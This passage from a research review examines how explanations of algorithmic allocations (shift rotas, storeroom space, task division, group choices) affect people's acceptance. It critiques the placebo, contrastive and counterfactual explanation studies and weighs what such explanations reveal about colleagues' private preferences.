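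According to *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?* (Bobocel and Zdaniuk, 2005), a review of the field, "retaliation" in the combined studies behind the 43% figure covers anger, blame and stress as well as theft and complaints. So the figure does not mean that explanations prevent 43% of thefts. There is also no separate figure for the worst outcomes, which would be needed for a comparison with the voting experiment. The review adds that most of the experiments compared an explanation with none, as the voting experiment did.

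Shaw and colleagues also found that excuses work better than justifications. In this research, someone who gives an excuse admits that the outcome is bad but denies responsibility for it. Someone who gives a justification accepts responsibility but plays down the harm or appeals to a higher goal. An allocation program's explanations can resemble either. If Ana hears that no permitted schedule could have given her the morning, that resembles an excuse because nobody could have decided otherwise. If she hears that Ben would have lost 6 points, that is a justification because the manager could have made the swap and chose not to. People might therefore accept a refusal more readily when their wish was impossible than when granting it would have left someone else worse off, though nobody seems to have tested this on allocations.

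Fair treatment usually softens people's reactions to bad outcomes, but Brockner and Wiesenfeld found that this pattern tended to reverse when people rated themselves. In three studies by Schroth and Shah, for example, the outcome affected students' self-esteem more when the procedure was fair, perhaps because people who do badly under a fair procedure have nobody else to blame. Brockner (2002), in *Making sense of procedural fairness*, therefore limits the usual pattern to people's support for decisions, decision makers and organisations. A student who learns that everyone admitted to a school had higher scores than hers may accept the refusal but think less of herself.

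### More room to improve, more attention, or real persuasion?

Explanations might seem to help most after the worst outcomes simply because unhappy people have more room to move up the rating scale. Suppose that without an explanation, people rate their acceptance at 3.5 when their second choice wins and at 2.5 when their third choice wins. An explanation that closed 20% of the gap to 5 in both cases would add 0.3 points in the first and 0.5 in the second, so it would look more effective after the worse outcome. Suryanarayana and colleagues report the range of 13% to 22% only for everyone together, so it doesn't show whether explanations helped more after worse outcomes.

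Brockner and Wiesenfeld considered a simpler version of this objection, that winners' ratings are already too close to the top of the scale to rise much. In a mock trial run by LaTour, participants who won under an unfair procedure gave an average rating of 8.83 out of 9 on one measure, so a fair procedure could hardly have raised it. Participants who lost under the unfair procedure averaged 1.45. But on another measure the winners averaged only 5.25, and a fair procedure still raised the losers' ratings more. In the other studies that reported averages, ratings were rarely near the top of the scale, so a hard ceiling doesn't explain the pattern in general. It may still be harder to move someone from 5 to 6 than from 2 to 3, which would be enough to produce the pattern.

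A second possibility is that people pay more attention to explanations after a loss. Brockner and Wiesenfeld note that people ask "why?" more often when an event is unexpected or bad, and they argue that this effort to make sense of events underlies all the main theories of the pattern. In the voting experiment, people whose third choice won may have read the reasons more carefully, but the researchers report no measure of reading time or recall. Attention also can't fully explain the pattern. The votes and bonuses were the same whether B or C won, so people should have been equally attentive in both cases, yet explanations helped much more when C won.

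That difference suggests that the explanations persuaded people, as does the fall in the share who thought another candidate should have won. There is some similar evidence from workplaces. In *Procedural Fairness, Outcome Favorability, and Judgments of an Authority's Responsibility*, Brockner, Fishman and colleagues ran three studies of how people decide whom to hold responsible for an unfavourable outcome. In two of them, fair procedures seemed to improve employees' reactions by changing how far they held the authority responsible. This suggests that the employees changed their minds about something specific and weren't just in a better mood.

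Persuasion could also explain why people with the worst outcome gained most in the voting experiment, because some of the reasons were more informative to them. A participant who had ranked C last would learn that only 7 of the other 28 voters had done the same, and might well reconsider whether C was a bad choice for the group. A participant who had ranked C second would learn less, because she already had a fairly good opinion of C.

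The voting experiment, unlike Zehtabi and colleagues' tests of CMAoE, had no placebo explanation, so some of the improvement may have come from receiving any reply at all.

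## How much do "why not" answers change satisfaction and the wish to complain?

The best test so far of computed "why not" answers is Zehtabi and colleagues' first user study of CMAoE. CMAoE works out what would happen if the program granted a person's wish. Compared with a placebo explanation, a full contrastive explanation raised people's satisfaction with a bad allocation by about one point on a 1-to-5 scale and reduced their wish to complain by almost as much. On average, they were still dissatisfied. The study is good evidence that the content of an explanation matters, but not that the contrast does, because no participant received a descriptive explanation.

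### Why compare an explanation with an empty one?

A placebo explanation shows how much of an explanation's benefit comes from getting any reply at all. The idea goes back to an experiment with a photocopier. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, describe how an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a university copier and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more. These are the shares who agreed:

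| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but no better than giving no reason for a big one. Langer and colleagues argue that people agree out of habit when they hear something that sounds like a reason, and only think about its content when agreeing would take some effort. Each percentage comes from 15 to 25 people, so the exact figures don't mean much. But losing a place or a shift is more like being asked for a big favour than a small one, which suggests that an empty explanation of a bad allocation should achieve very little.

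Empty explanations from software can increase acceptance when little is at stake. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, asked 30 people to plan meals with an app for a mother who dislikes salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. None of the 10 people given no explanation chose it, but 4 of the 10 given placebo explanations did, as did 4 of the 10 given real ones. Ratings of trust followed a similar pattern. The groups were tiny, and one of the placebos claimed that the recommended meal would give the best result, so it wasn't entirely empty. Still, the researchers reasonably recommend comparing explanations with placebos as well as with no explanation.

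Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, reach the same conclusion from an experiment with a chess tutor. Some learners read why a recommended move was good, for example that it "forks the king and rook with your pawn". Others read only that the move was "the most advantageous", which they already knew. The two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction.

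Zehtabi and colleagues justify their own placebo by citing a different kind of study, *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022). The researchers in that study told people that an AI would adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them, when it did nothing. People expected to do better with this imaginary help, and in the second of two experiments they also rated their performance more highly afterwards, although they did not make significantly fewer errors. These results are a good reason to worry about what participants believe about a system, but they aren't evidence about empty explanations.

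### Four bad outcomes and three replies

Zehtabi and colleagues recruited 207 computer science students and gave each two or three of four problems: sharing a storeroom, allocating tasks, seating wedding guests and routing delivery vehicles. They deliberately made each solution very unfavourable to the person the participant was playing.

In the storeroom problem, participants played Tal, who could store only a computer and a fan. They rated from 1 to 5 their satisfaction with the allocation and their agreement with the statement "I would like to make a complaint about my allocation". Then they read that Tal was dissatisfied and had asked why the program left out the bed. In reply, they received the placebo ("Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated"), the abstract explanation ("Total utility would decrease") or the full explanation, which added the size of the decrease and a table of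 who would gain or lose what.

They rated this reply and then answered the first two questions again. The researchers discarded 34 sets of answers from people who had misunderstood the problem, which left 345. (Those figures add up to 379, but 207 people with at least two problems each should have produced 414 or more. The paper does not explain the difference.)

| Problem | Average rating | Before any reply | After placebo | After abstract | After full |
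|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storeroom | Satisfaction | 1.52 | 1.58 | 2.20 | 2.77 |
| | Wish to complain | 4.32 | 4.11 | 3.79 | 2.97 |
| Tasks | Satisfaction | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.70 | 2.59 |
| | Wish to complain | 3.82 | 4.00 | 2.67 | 2.89 |
| Wedding | Satisfaction | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 2.54 |
| | Wish to complain | 4.42 | 4.15 | 3.77 | 3.42 |
| Routing | Satisfaction | 2.14 | 2.04 | 2.63 | 2.92 |
| | Wish to complain | 3.89 | 3.64 | 3.29 | 2.85 |

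(The "before" figures combine everyone who worked on a problem. Between 24 and 36 people received each reply.)

The placebo barely changed either measure. Across the four problems, average satisfaction was 1.65 before any reply and 1.66 after the placebo, and the wish to complain fell only from 4.11 to 3.98. This fits the photocopier result for big favours. The placebo group also answered the same questions twice, so repetition alone does not explain the effect of the other two replies.

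After the full explanation, satisfaction averaged 2.71 and the wish to complain 3.03. These differ from the placebo averages by 1.04 and 0.94 points, which are large effects for a short table. On satisfaction, the full explanation closed between 28% and 35% of the gap between the placebo group's average and the maximum of 5. Explanations in the voting experiment closed only 13% to 22% of the corresponding gap, even though they were compared with no explanation. The two experiments' questions and participants were too different for this comparison to mean much, but it suggests that an explanation can still show a benefit when compared with a placebo.

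### People were still unhappy

No group's average satisfaction reached 3, which meant neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. The highest was 2.92, for the full explanation of the delivery routes. Zehtabi and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that their method explains a bad outcome without changing it.

The wish to complain changed more in practical terms. Before any reply, participants on average agreed that they would like to complain. After the full explanation, they were close to neutral in three of the four problems and still leaned towards complaining only in the wedding problem. Someone can evidently dislike an allocation and still see little point in contesting it. If acceptance means willingness to go along with a decision, these figures are more encouraging than the satisfaction ratings. However, participants only said whether they would like to complain, and they had no way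 to file a complaint.

People were also more satisfied with the full explanation than with the allocation it explained. Depending on the problem, they rated their satisfaction between 3.00 and 3.63 for the explanation and between 2.54 and 2.92 for the allocation.

The result for tasks is less secure than the others. Zehtabi and colleagues write that both contrastive explanations improved ratings significantly more than the placebo in every problem. But they report in an appendix that, for tasks, the overall test of whether the change depended on the type of reply was not quite significant (p = .08 for satisfaction and .07 for the wish to complain). This is surprising because the groups' ratings after the replies were far apart. One possible reason is that the placebo group happened to be less satisfied from the start, which would not show in the combined "before" figures. The appendix also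 gives the same test statistic, 11.29, for both wedding measures, which may be a copying error.

### Did the contrast make the difference?

The abstract explanation, only four words long, produced about three-quarters of the full explanation's gain in satisfaction over the placebo and a little over 60% of its reduction in the wish to complain. Much of the abstract explanation's reduction came from the task problem. In the other three problems, the wish to complain was only about a third of a point lower than after the placebo.

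The abstract explanation, "Total utility would decrease," seems to have told participants nothing they didn't already know. In the storeroom problem they had read that the solution was optimal, and the researchers kept only the answers of people who passed a comprehension question, such as one about the algorithm's goal. Anyone who knows that a program has found the highest possible total can work out that adding the bed would not raise it. Eiband and colleagues wrote their placebo explanations to add nothing people could not infer from the scenario. By that standard, the abstract explanation is close to a placebo.

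Participants may not have drawn the inference until they read it in the reply. That would be a benefit of contrastive explanations, since applying a general fact to one's own case takes some effort. But the official placebo may also have been unusually weak. It opens with an apology and has no "because", so it sounds more like a refusal to answer than an empty reason. A better placebo might be "Your bed is not included because of the way the algorithm allocated the space." If that sentence did as well as the abstract explanation, the benefit would come from sounding like a reason.

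A descriptive explanation would have been even more useful for comparison. For example, "This allocation has the highest total utility" contains nearly the same information as the abstract explanation but does not mention the bed. To match the full explanation, the researchers could have listed the items everyone was storing and how much each person valued them. Without groups that received such descriptions, the study shows that some reasons work better than a brush-off, but not that they do so because they address the foil.

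Two other features of the design could have affected the results, probably in opposite directions. First, the researchers chose the foil. Participants could see that Ziv was storing five items and Tal only two, so some may have cared more about Ziv's allocation than about the bed. An explanation about the bed wouldn't have answered their question, which may have reduced the benefit. Second, each participant saw a different type of reply with each problem. Someone who had just read a detailed table about wedding guests might find "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated" especially annoying in the storeroom problem. That would make the placebo look worse than if participants had seen it alone.

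### Contrastive against counterfactual

In a second study, Zehtabi and colleagues compared the full contrastive explanation with a counterfactual one generated by a method from Korikov and Beck. The 40 participants were computer science students or graduates, and the problems involved a storeroom and a wedding.

| Problem | Average rating | Before | After contrastive | After counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
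| Storeroom | Satisfaction | 1.37 | 2.68 | 2.19 |
| | Wish to complain | 4.42 | 3.05 | 3.81 |
| Wedding | Satisfaction | 3.23 | 3.09 | 3.00 |
| | Wish to complain | 3.27 | 2.59 | 2.60 |

In the storeroom problem, the contrastive explanation reduced the wish to complain significantly more than the counterfactual one. In the wedding problem, the two explanations had about the same effect on the wish to complain, and neither raised satisfaction.

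The researchers had made three predictions, and their conclusions are more favourable than the results:

| Prediction: contrastive explanations will... | Stated conclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| raise satisfaction with the allocation more | confirmed | no significant difference in either problem (p = .2 and .9) |
| reduce the wish to complain more | partially satisfied | significant for the storeroom only |
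| get better ratings as explanations | confirmed | significant on all seven statements for the storeroom and on none for the wedding |

The p-values for satisfaction appear only in the appendix. The appendix also shows that in the wedding problem, the counterfactual explanation scored slightly higher on two of the seven statements, about whether the explanation was satisfying and whether it showed how reliable the system was. The main text gives the impression that the contrastive explanation scored higher throughout. The abstract's claim that people "preferred or equally preferred" contrastive explanations is fair if "equally" means that the study found no significant difference. The conclusion overstates the results by claiming simply that people prefer contrastive explanations to counterfactual ones.

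With only about 20 people reading each explanation, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The contrastive explanation scored 0.49 points higher on satisfaction in the storeroom problem, and a larger study might well confirm that difference.

The wedding result is less damaging to contrastive explanations than it looks, because the participants weren't very unhappy to begin with. Their satisfaction started at 3.23, compared with 1.14 in the first study's wedding problem. The wish to complain still fell by about 0.7 points after both explanations. There was no placebo group this time, so some of that drop may have come from simply getting a reply or answering the question again.

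The storeroom may also have been a particularly bad case for counterfactual explanations. Using the first study's figures, Tal's bed would have needed a score above 17 to be given space, on a scale that stopped at 5. Tal could do nothing with that information, while the contrastive explanation at least shows what other people would lose. A counterfactual explanation might do much better when the change it describes is possible, as it did among people who imagined a bank refusing them a loan. The study therefore supports contrastive explanations over counterfactual ones for some allocations, but it does not settle how contrastive explanations compare with descriptive ones.

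### Did people find AITA's allocations fair?

AITA divides tasks by simulating a negotiation. When someone objects, it shows how the negotiation would continue from that person's own proposal. Zahedi and colleagues tested it in two studies with students, who each played one of two people sharing the work.

In the first study, 38 students considered two scenarios, one as a sous-chef dividing three cooking tasks with a chef and the other as a senior student dividing five parts of a class project with a junior one. They saw AITA's allocation alongside two or three alternatives, each moving one task to the other person, and could either call AITA's allocation fair or choose an alternative. In the second study, 40 graduate students did the same for three tasks in writing a research paper.

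The share of participants who found AITA's allocation fair was 84.2% for cooking, 86.4% for the class project and 55% for the paper. Participants answered before seeing any explanation, so the figures reflect the allocations alone. They are hard to interpret without another method for comparison, because an even split or the best division for the team might have satisfied just as many people. The drop to 55% for the paper suggests that the result depends a good deal on the tasks.

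The people who objected are more interesting than the participants who played Tal, because they chose their own foil. AITA predicts which alternative a person will propose, and going by the percentages, 24 of the 29 objections matched its prediction. Some matches would have happened by chance, since people had only two or three alternatives to choose from, but the result is encouraging for programs that have to guess which alternative a dissatisfied person has in mind.

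### How convincing were AITA's explanations?

In the first study, people who objected saw three explanations together and rated each from 1 to 5. The "vacuous" one simply stated that the other person would not accept their proposal and that it would not ensure good overall performance. The "verbose" one listed everyone's costs and the team's performance for every possible division of the tasks. The third was AITA's negotiation. The published paper leaves out the average ratings, but Zahedi and colleagues included them in the 2020 version:

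| Explanation | Cooking: understandable | Cooking: convincing | Class project: understandable | Class project: convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | 4.5 | 2.33 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Verbose | 4.3 | 4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Negotiation | 4.5 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

These ratings come from only six people who objected to the cooking allocation and five who objected to the class project. The figures in the published tests imply even fewer answers, with nine ratings for each explanation, or 27 in total.

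In the 2024 paper, Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the negotiation was the most convincing explanation in both scenarios, but in the earlier averages it tied with the verbose explanation for cooking. The three explanations differed significantly in how convincing they were (p = .001), mainly because the vacuous one did so badly. A rough calculation from the published rankings suggests that the negotiation's lead over the verbose explanation could easily be due to chance.

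The researchers also conclude that all three explanations were equally understandable. They counted explanations as equal if the averages differed by less than 1.5 points, a very generous margin on a five-point scale. For the class project, the negotiation was the least understandable of the three.

The vacuous explanation is a useful baseline for testing whether showing the negotiation convinces people more than asserting its result. It still gives a contrastive reason, that the other person would refuse, so it is not a placebo. Its low score therefore shows that a bare contrast is not enough when people can see a better explanation next to it. CMAoE's abstract explanation was just as bare, but it did well among people who saw it on its own. Seeing explanations side by side probably makes people more critical of the short ones.

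The verbose explanation tests whether selecting the relevant facts helps. With two people and three cooking tasks there are only eight possible divisions, so participants could read the whole list and check their own proposal. With five tasks there are 32, and the list became less convincing than the negotiation. The verbose explanation is the closest to a descriptive explanation in any of these studies, since it gives the facts without comparing the outcome with the foil. But it also differs from the negotiation in length and content, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the contrast either.

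In the second study, the 18 people who objected to the division of the research paper saw only the negotiation. On average they found it understandable and moderately convincing. Zahedi and colleagues suggest in the 2020 version that people who see only one explanation may assume a more convincing one exists. Without a baseline, the study can't show whether a placebo would have convinced the participants just as well. The researchers also don't report, for either study, whether anyone who objected came to see the allocation as fair after reading the explanation.

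## What should the answer contain, and what should it leave out?

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided which alternative the explanation covered, how much detail it gave, and whose preferences it revealed. Designers of real systems have to make the same choices, and there is fairly little evidence on them.

### Which alternative should the answer address?

A program can ask people for their foil, assume that it is whatever they ranked first, or predict it from what people usually want.

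The easiest option is to assume that people are asking why they didn't get their stated first choice, which works for Ana. It fails when people don't state what they want most. In the school example, student 2 cautiously ranked C first and got it, so the program would find nothing to explain, although she may well wonder why she isn't at A. The same problem arises with voters who abandon their favourite for the leader in a poll. Suryanarayana and colleagues add that in polls for meeting times, people also tick unpopular slots, perhaps to look cooperative. They won't want to hear why those slots lost.

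In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of choosing the foil. Their 628 participants picked the best of seven exercises for fictional people. For Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI recommended pilates. One group read an explanation of its merits. A second read why pilates was better for her than resistance training, which a model trained on other people's answers had predicted as the most likely mistake. A third read a comparison with a randomly chosen exercise. A fourth chose an exercise first and then read a comparison with their choice, and a fifth had no AI. After 14 such tasks, everyone did five more without help.

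| Group | Correct answers without help (adjusted for earlier performance) |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| Descriptive explanation | 39% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% |
| Contrastive, participant's own choice as foil | 43% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% |

People learned significantly more from explanations with a predicted foil than from descriptive explanations. They also learned more than people given a random foil, though that difference was not quite significant (p = .09), and more than people whose own choice was the foil, though that difference could easily be chance. So a good prediction of the foil may work about as well as asking people for their own choice.

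Asking people to choose first also left them feeling less competent and less free than those who read about a predicted foil, probably because the AI seemed to be correcting them. This may matter less in an allocation, because Ana states her wishes before the program decides, and an explanation doesn't have to imply that she was wrong to want the morning. Buçinca and colleagues also measured learning, not acceptance, and their participants had no stake in Natalie's exercise.

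Their model made the same prediction for everyone, but an allocation program usually knows something about each person. AITA's predictions matched most of the objections people raised, although there were only two or three alternatives to choose from. A sensible design would start with the program's best guess at each person's question and let them replace it with their own.

### Can people ask the question they have in mind?

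Inviting questions doesn't help much if people can't think of any. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) reports that pilot users of a planning tool often struggled to formulate questions and asked only a narrow range. It then tests two ways of helping them.

In the main experiment, 131 people had 15 minutes to plan a family's day. They chose among 19 activities worth between 1 and 3 points each, many of which clashed. To ask questions, 65 people used templates, such as "Why is this not satisfied?" The other 66 could type questions freely or click on suggestions from a language model. In both groups, a conventional solver worked out which activities clashed. The language model only translated questions into a form the solver could use and turned the answers into prose.

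The language-model group rated their interface significantly higher for helping them improve their plans and for making the task easier. But their average score, 20.8 out of 27, was not significantly different from the template group's 20.5. In the language-model group, but not the template group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher. The conversations may have helped those who used them most, or keen participants may just have asked more and planned better.

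The suggested questions strongly influenced what people asked. Participants took about 62% of their questions from the suggestions, and asked whether an activity could fit much more often than why it had been left out. An employer whose rota software suggests "Could I have any other shift?" will probably hear fewer complaints about who got the morning shift.

A language model can also misunderstand the question. In a sample of 100 questions, it identified both the type and the topic correctly 91 times, and most of its mistakes only led to a request for clarification. The tool shows users its interpretation of a question before answering, which seems a good precaution. Leaving the reasoning to a solver also matters. The course-scheduling system in *TRACE-cs* (2024), which divides the work in a similar way, gave perfectly accurate explanations, a significant improvement on language models working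 alone.

The participants in Fouilhé and colleagues' study weren't competing with other people, since the only conflicts were between activities in their own plan. The study shows that people like asking questions this way, but it doesn't show that doing so would help them accept losing a place to someone else.

### How long should the answer be?

A comparison between two allocations can involve dozens of people. Rachmut and colleagues' software explains solutions that several people's programs have worked out together. It shortens the comparison by listing the alternative's costs from largest to smallest and stopping once they add up to at least the cost of the actual solution, which is enough to show that the alternative is no better.

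They tested whether people prefer short explanations by recruiting 130 people and analysing the answers of 127. Each participant imagined having to attend two meetings with colleagues. The system had scheduled them for the afternoon and evening, and the participant asked why they could not be at noon and in the afternoon instead. Everyone had rated the time slots from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). Putting together the figures from the different explanations gives the full comparison:

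| Rating | Actual schedule | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| You, first meeting | 3 | 4 |
| Bob, first meeting | 1 | 7 |
| Charlie, first meeting | 1 | 3 |
| You, second meeting | 3 | 2 |
| Bob, second meeting | 1 | 4 |
| David, second meeting | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 22 |

All the explanations began with the ratings for the actual schedule. The shortest then gave two ratings for the alternative, the participant's 4 and Bob's 7, which already add up to 11. One group compared this explanation with a version that gave three ratings for the alternative (4, 3 and 4), and the other compared it with a version that gave four (4, 3, 2 and 2). Each set also adds up to 11.

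In the first group, 64% found the shorter explanation easier to understand, and the same share would rather use it to explain the schedule to someone else. In the second group, the figures were 81% and 78%. The researchers did not ask whether participants accepted the schedule.

The reasons each text gave, as well as its length, may explain the result. Bob's 7 is the best single reason against the alternative, and both of the longer versions left it out. Participants therefore chose between a short text with a strong reason and a longer one with several weak reasons. All the texts also gave the alternative's score as "at least 11", against 10 for the actual schedule, which made the decision look close when the alternative's real total was 22. Someone who badly wanted earlier meetings might accept a gap of 12 points but argue about a gap of 1. Giving the real total as well as Bob's 7 would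 take only a few more words.

Other studies support giving more detail. Ahn and Alikhani's participants generally liked the most complete explanation best. People were more satisfied with a full explanation than with an abstract one in most of Zehtabi and colleagues' problems.

Longer explanations may suit more complex allocations, but the evidence for this is weak. Although the meeting problem was simple, which fits the idea, the results from AITA suggest the opposite. A list of every possible division of the work was as convincing as the simulated negotiation when there were three tasks, and less convincing when there were five. Very few people rated those explanations, and nobody seems to have varied length and complexity in the same experiment, so complexity remains a possible explanation.

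The content of the extra words probably matters more. The longer texts about meetings used more arithmetic to reach the same conclusion, while Ahn and Alikhani's complete explanations mentioned additional factors that affected the decision. Maruf and colleagues similarly found that people valued a longer explanation when it dealt with something surprising. The studies also used different questions, and an explanation that is easy to pass on isn't necessarily the most satisfying.

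*Explaining Ridesharing* (Zar, Hazon and Azaria, 2021) examines which facts about the alternatives a program should give passengers in a shared taxi. A passenger might be more satisfied, for example, on hearing that a private taxi would have cost 50% more. In the paper's theoretical model, a perfectly rational program has to reveal everything about the alternatives, presumably because passengers would take silence as a bad sign. But real people were more satisfied when a program chose the facts by learning from other people's feedback than when it revealed everything or chose at random. This supports selecting facts carefully over just giving more or fewer of them, though it doesn't show that the most satisfying facts are the fairest summary.

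### What does Ana learn about Ben?

An explanation of a rota may have to mention what a colleague wants, which, unlike a taxi fare, can be private. In the three-worker example, Ana can learn something about Ben before she asks for an explanation. If she knows that the program maximises the total score, she can work out that Ben would lose at least as much from a swap as the 3 points she would gain, because otherwise the program would have chosen the swap.

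Each more detailed answer tells her more:

| What the manager tells Ana | What she can work out about Ben |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the rota and the program's goal | he would lose at least 3 points by moving to the evening |
| "The total would fall if you had the morning" | he would lose more than 3 |
| "The total would fall by at least 3" | he would lose at least 6 |
| "If you swapped with Ben, you would gain 3 and he would lose 6" | he would lose exactly 6 |
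| A table of everyone's scores for the shifts that change | he scored the morning 8 and the evening 2 |

A good compromise would be to tell Ana that Ben would lose more from the swap than she would gain. This gives the decisive reason and reveals no more than saying that the total would fall. It does reveal that Ben would rather avoid evenings, but so would any honest answer about the swap. The drawback is that Ana can't check the figures or see how close the decision was.

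Leaving out Ben's name would do very little to protect him, since the rota shows who has the morning. Leaving out names might protect people much better in a hospital with hundreds of nurses. *Explaining Preference-Driven Schedules* (Pozanco, Mosca and colleagues, 2022) describes EXPRES, a system that explains why a schedule did not satisfy somebody's preference and removes references that would identify colleagues.

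Another option is to change the numbers slightly. According to Suryanarayana and colleagues, Gal and colleagues did this to housemates' valuations of their rooms before showing them to other people. The manager could report Ben's score for the evening as 3 instead of 2. The swap would still look worse than the actual schedule, but the explanation would contain a false number, whereas "more than you would gain" is true and protects Ben at least as well.

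### Would people rather hear a rule than a colleague's reasons?

In *A Logic-Based Framework for Explainable Agent Scheduling Problems*, Vasileiou, Xu and Yeoh measure privacy loss by counting the facts in an explanation that the person asking has no right to see. In their example, Thanos asks why he has neither a morning nor an afternoon shift. The program could tell him that Rose had priority for the morning or that Vicky had priority for the afternoon. If Thanos is allowed to see Rose's preferences but not Vicky's, the first explanation has a privacy loss of 0 and the second a loss of 1, so the program gives the first.

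This is easy to calculate, but it treats every private fact as equally sensitive, so a colleague's preference for mornings counts as much as a regular hospital appointment. A designer could improve the measure by giving more sensitive facts more weight.

The researchers also asked 60 people to imagine that a scheduling program had failed to satisfy their own preference. Participants chose between an explanation that named a colleague and gave that colleague's private constraint, and one that gave only a public rule. About 83% chose the public rule. When asked what such explanations should include in general, 88% said only public information.

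This is good evidence that people dislike explanations that expose their colleagues, at least when they have nothing real at stake, but weaker evidence that public rules satisfy them. 54% of those who chose the rule were satisfied with it, so fewer than half of all participants both chose it and were satisfied. The researchers conclude that people find explanations based on public rules more satisfactory, but they do not report how satisfied people were with the alternative.

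A rule may also fail to explain the allocation. One rule in this example is that no two employees can work the same shift on the same day. Ana couldn't learn from it why Ben got the morning, because it applies equally to both of them. It is a poor answer by Lipton's test, and it also fails Vasileiou and colleagues' own definition, which requires an explanation to be sufficient to prove the result. They suggest deleting a colleague's private constraint when the program can't avoid using it, but what remains may no longer prove the result.

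Participants already knew the rules, so the explanation they preferred gave them little new information. People may choose it out of consideration for a colleague and still feel that their question hasn't been answered. The survey by Suryanarayana and colleagues mentions some contrary evidence from a rent-division study, in which people thought the result was fairer after seeing everyone's preferences and outcomes.

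### What could the person infer?

An explanation that states no private facts can still reveal them, because people can combine it with what they already know. In *Privacy-Aware Explanations for Team Formation*, Georgara, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Sierra try to detect such inferences before the person sees the explanation.

Their example is a teacher who uses software to divide a class into project teams. One pupil, Beth, wanted to work with her friend Alex and asks why the software put her with Jack. The program forms new teams with Beth and Alex together, much as CMAoE solves the problem again with Ana in the morning. It then compares Beth's actual team with the new one on whether the members have the right skills, how varied their personalities are, how much they like their project, and how well they get on. It picks the property that best justifies the actual team. Its explanation to Beth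 is that her team would have been less diverse in personality with Alex.

Before Beth sees this explanation, a second program estimates what she would conclude from it about her classmates. The designer limits how confident Beth may become about any private fact. If the limit is 50%, and the explanation would leave her 70% sure that Jack has a particular personality type, the system must look for another explanation or decline to answer.

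The explanation in this example could easily fail the test. Suppose the teams are pairs. Under the researchers' rule, a team is diverse if its members have different personality types, so if Beth and Alex would not be a diverse team, they must have the same type. Beth knows her own type, so she can deduce Alex's.

The same check would help with Ana's question by showing that removing Ben's name protects nothing. But the check relies on a good estimate of what people already know, and colleagues often know a lot about each other. A refusal can also be revealing. If the program usually answers questions about personality but refuses this one, Beth may guess that the answer would have given something away. Georgara and colleagues describe the method without testing it on users, so it is unclear how people would react to a refusal.

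### Does it help to mention what the other side wants?

An explanation can sometimes benefit from using another person's preferences without giving their details. Kleinerman, Rosenfeld and Kraus (2018), in *Providing Explanations for Recommendations in Reciprocal Environments*, studied this in online dating, where both people must agree to a match. A one-sided explanation gives Alice reasons she might like Bob, while a reciprocal one also gives reasons Bob might like her.

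They ran two experiments on a simulated dating site and one on a real site:

| Setting | Participants | Measure | One-sided | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no cost to accepting | 59 | relevance of the recommended match, from 1 to 5 | 3.76 | 3.34 |
| Simulated, a rejection costs points | 67 | recommendations accepted, out of 5 | 2.83 | 3.49 |
| Real dating site | 161 | share of viewed recommendations that led to a message | 36% | 53% |

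All three differences are significant. The extra information helped when people risked a rejection and hurt when they had nothing to lose. The researchers suggest that in the second case it may have distracted people or clashed with how they see themselves. Some participants said they were uncomfortable reading about the other person's preferences. These opposite effects are another reason to doubt that any one length suits every explanation.

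The real site did not let the researchers reveal anyone's preferences, so its reciprocal explanations described what the user might like about the other person but said only that the user seemed to fit that person's preferences and would probably get a positive reply. Users still sent more messages. A general statement about someone else's wishes can therefore influence what people do, although the researchers did not test whether a detailed one would have worked better.

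These explanations accompanied a suggestion, not a refusal, and they contained good news. Alice is probably glad to hear that Bob is likely to reply, but Ana has less reason to be glad that Ben would lose more from the swap than she would gain. Kleinerman and colleagues' results can't show whether such a short answer would satisfy her.

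## When do explanations fail, or win acceptance they should not?

Two fairly large, preregistered experiments found that explanations of group decisions had no effect. In a third experiment, in which groups divided real food, an explanation made some people think the result was less fair.

### Two experiments that found no effect

Barile, Najafian and colleagues, in *Toward Benchmarking Group Explanations*, recruited 400 people and analysed the answers of 399. Participants read about four friends choosing a restaurant, who had rated three options from 1 to 5:

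| | Alex | Anna | Sam | Leo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Restaurant B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Restaurant C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Each participant then saw a recommendation from one of five rules. Three of the rules pick B, for example because it has the highest total. A "least misery" rule picks A, because nobody rated it below 2. A "most pleasure" rule picks C, because Alex's 5 is the highest rating in the table.

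About a third of the participants got no explanation, a third read a short description of the rule, and a third read in more detail why the rule had picked that restaurant. They all rated whether the recommendation was fair to everyone, whether the friends would agree on it, and whether the friends would be satisfied.

The "most pleasure" rule scored far worse than the others on all three questions. The explanations made no detectable difference to the scores on any question (p-values from .71 to .87), and this did not depend on the rule. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one.

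The most likely reason is that the explanations told people little they couldn't already see. Everyone, including those who got no explanation, saw the friends' ratings and could quickly see that C suits only Alex. Barile and colleagues accept that explanations might help in a more complicated case. The voting experiment had a similar result when the winner's only advantage was obvious from the table.

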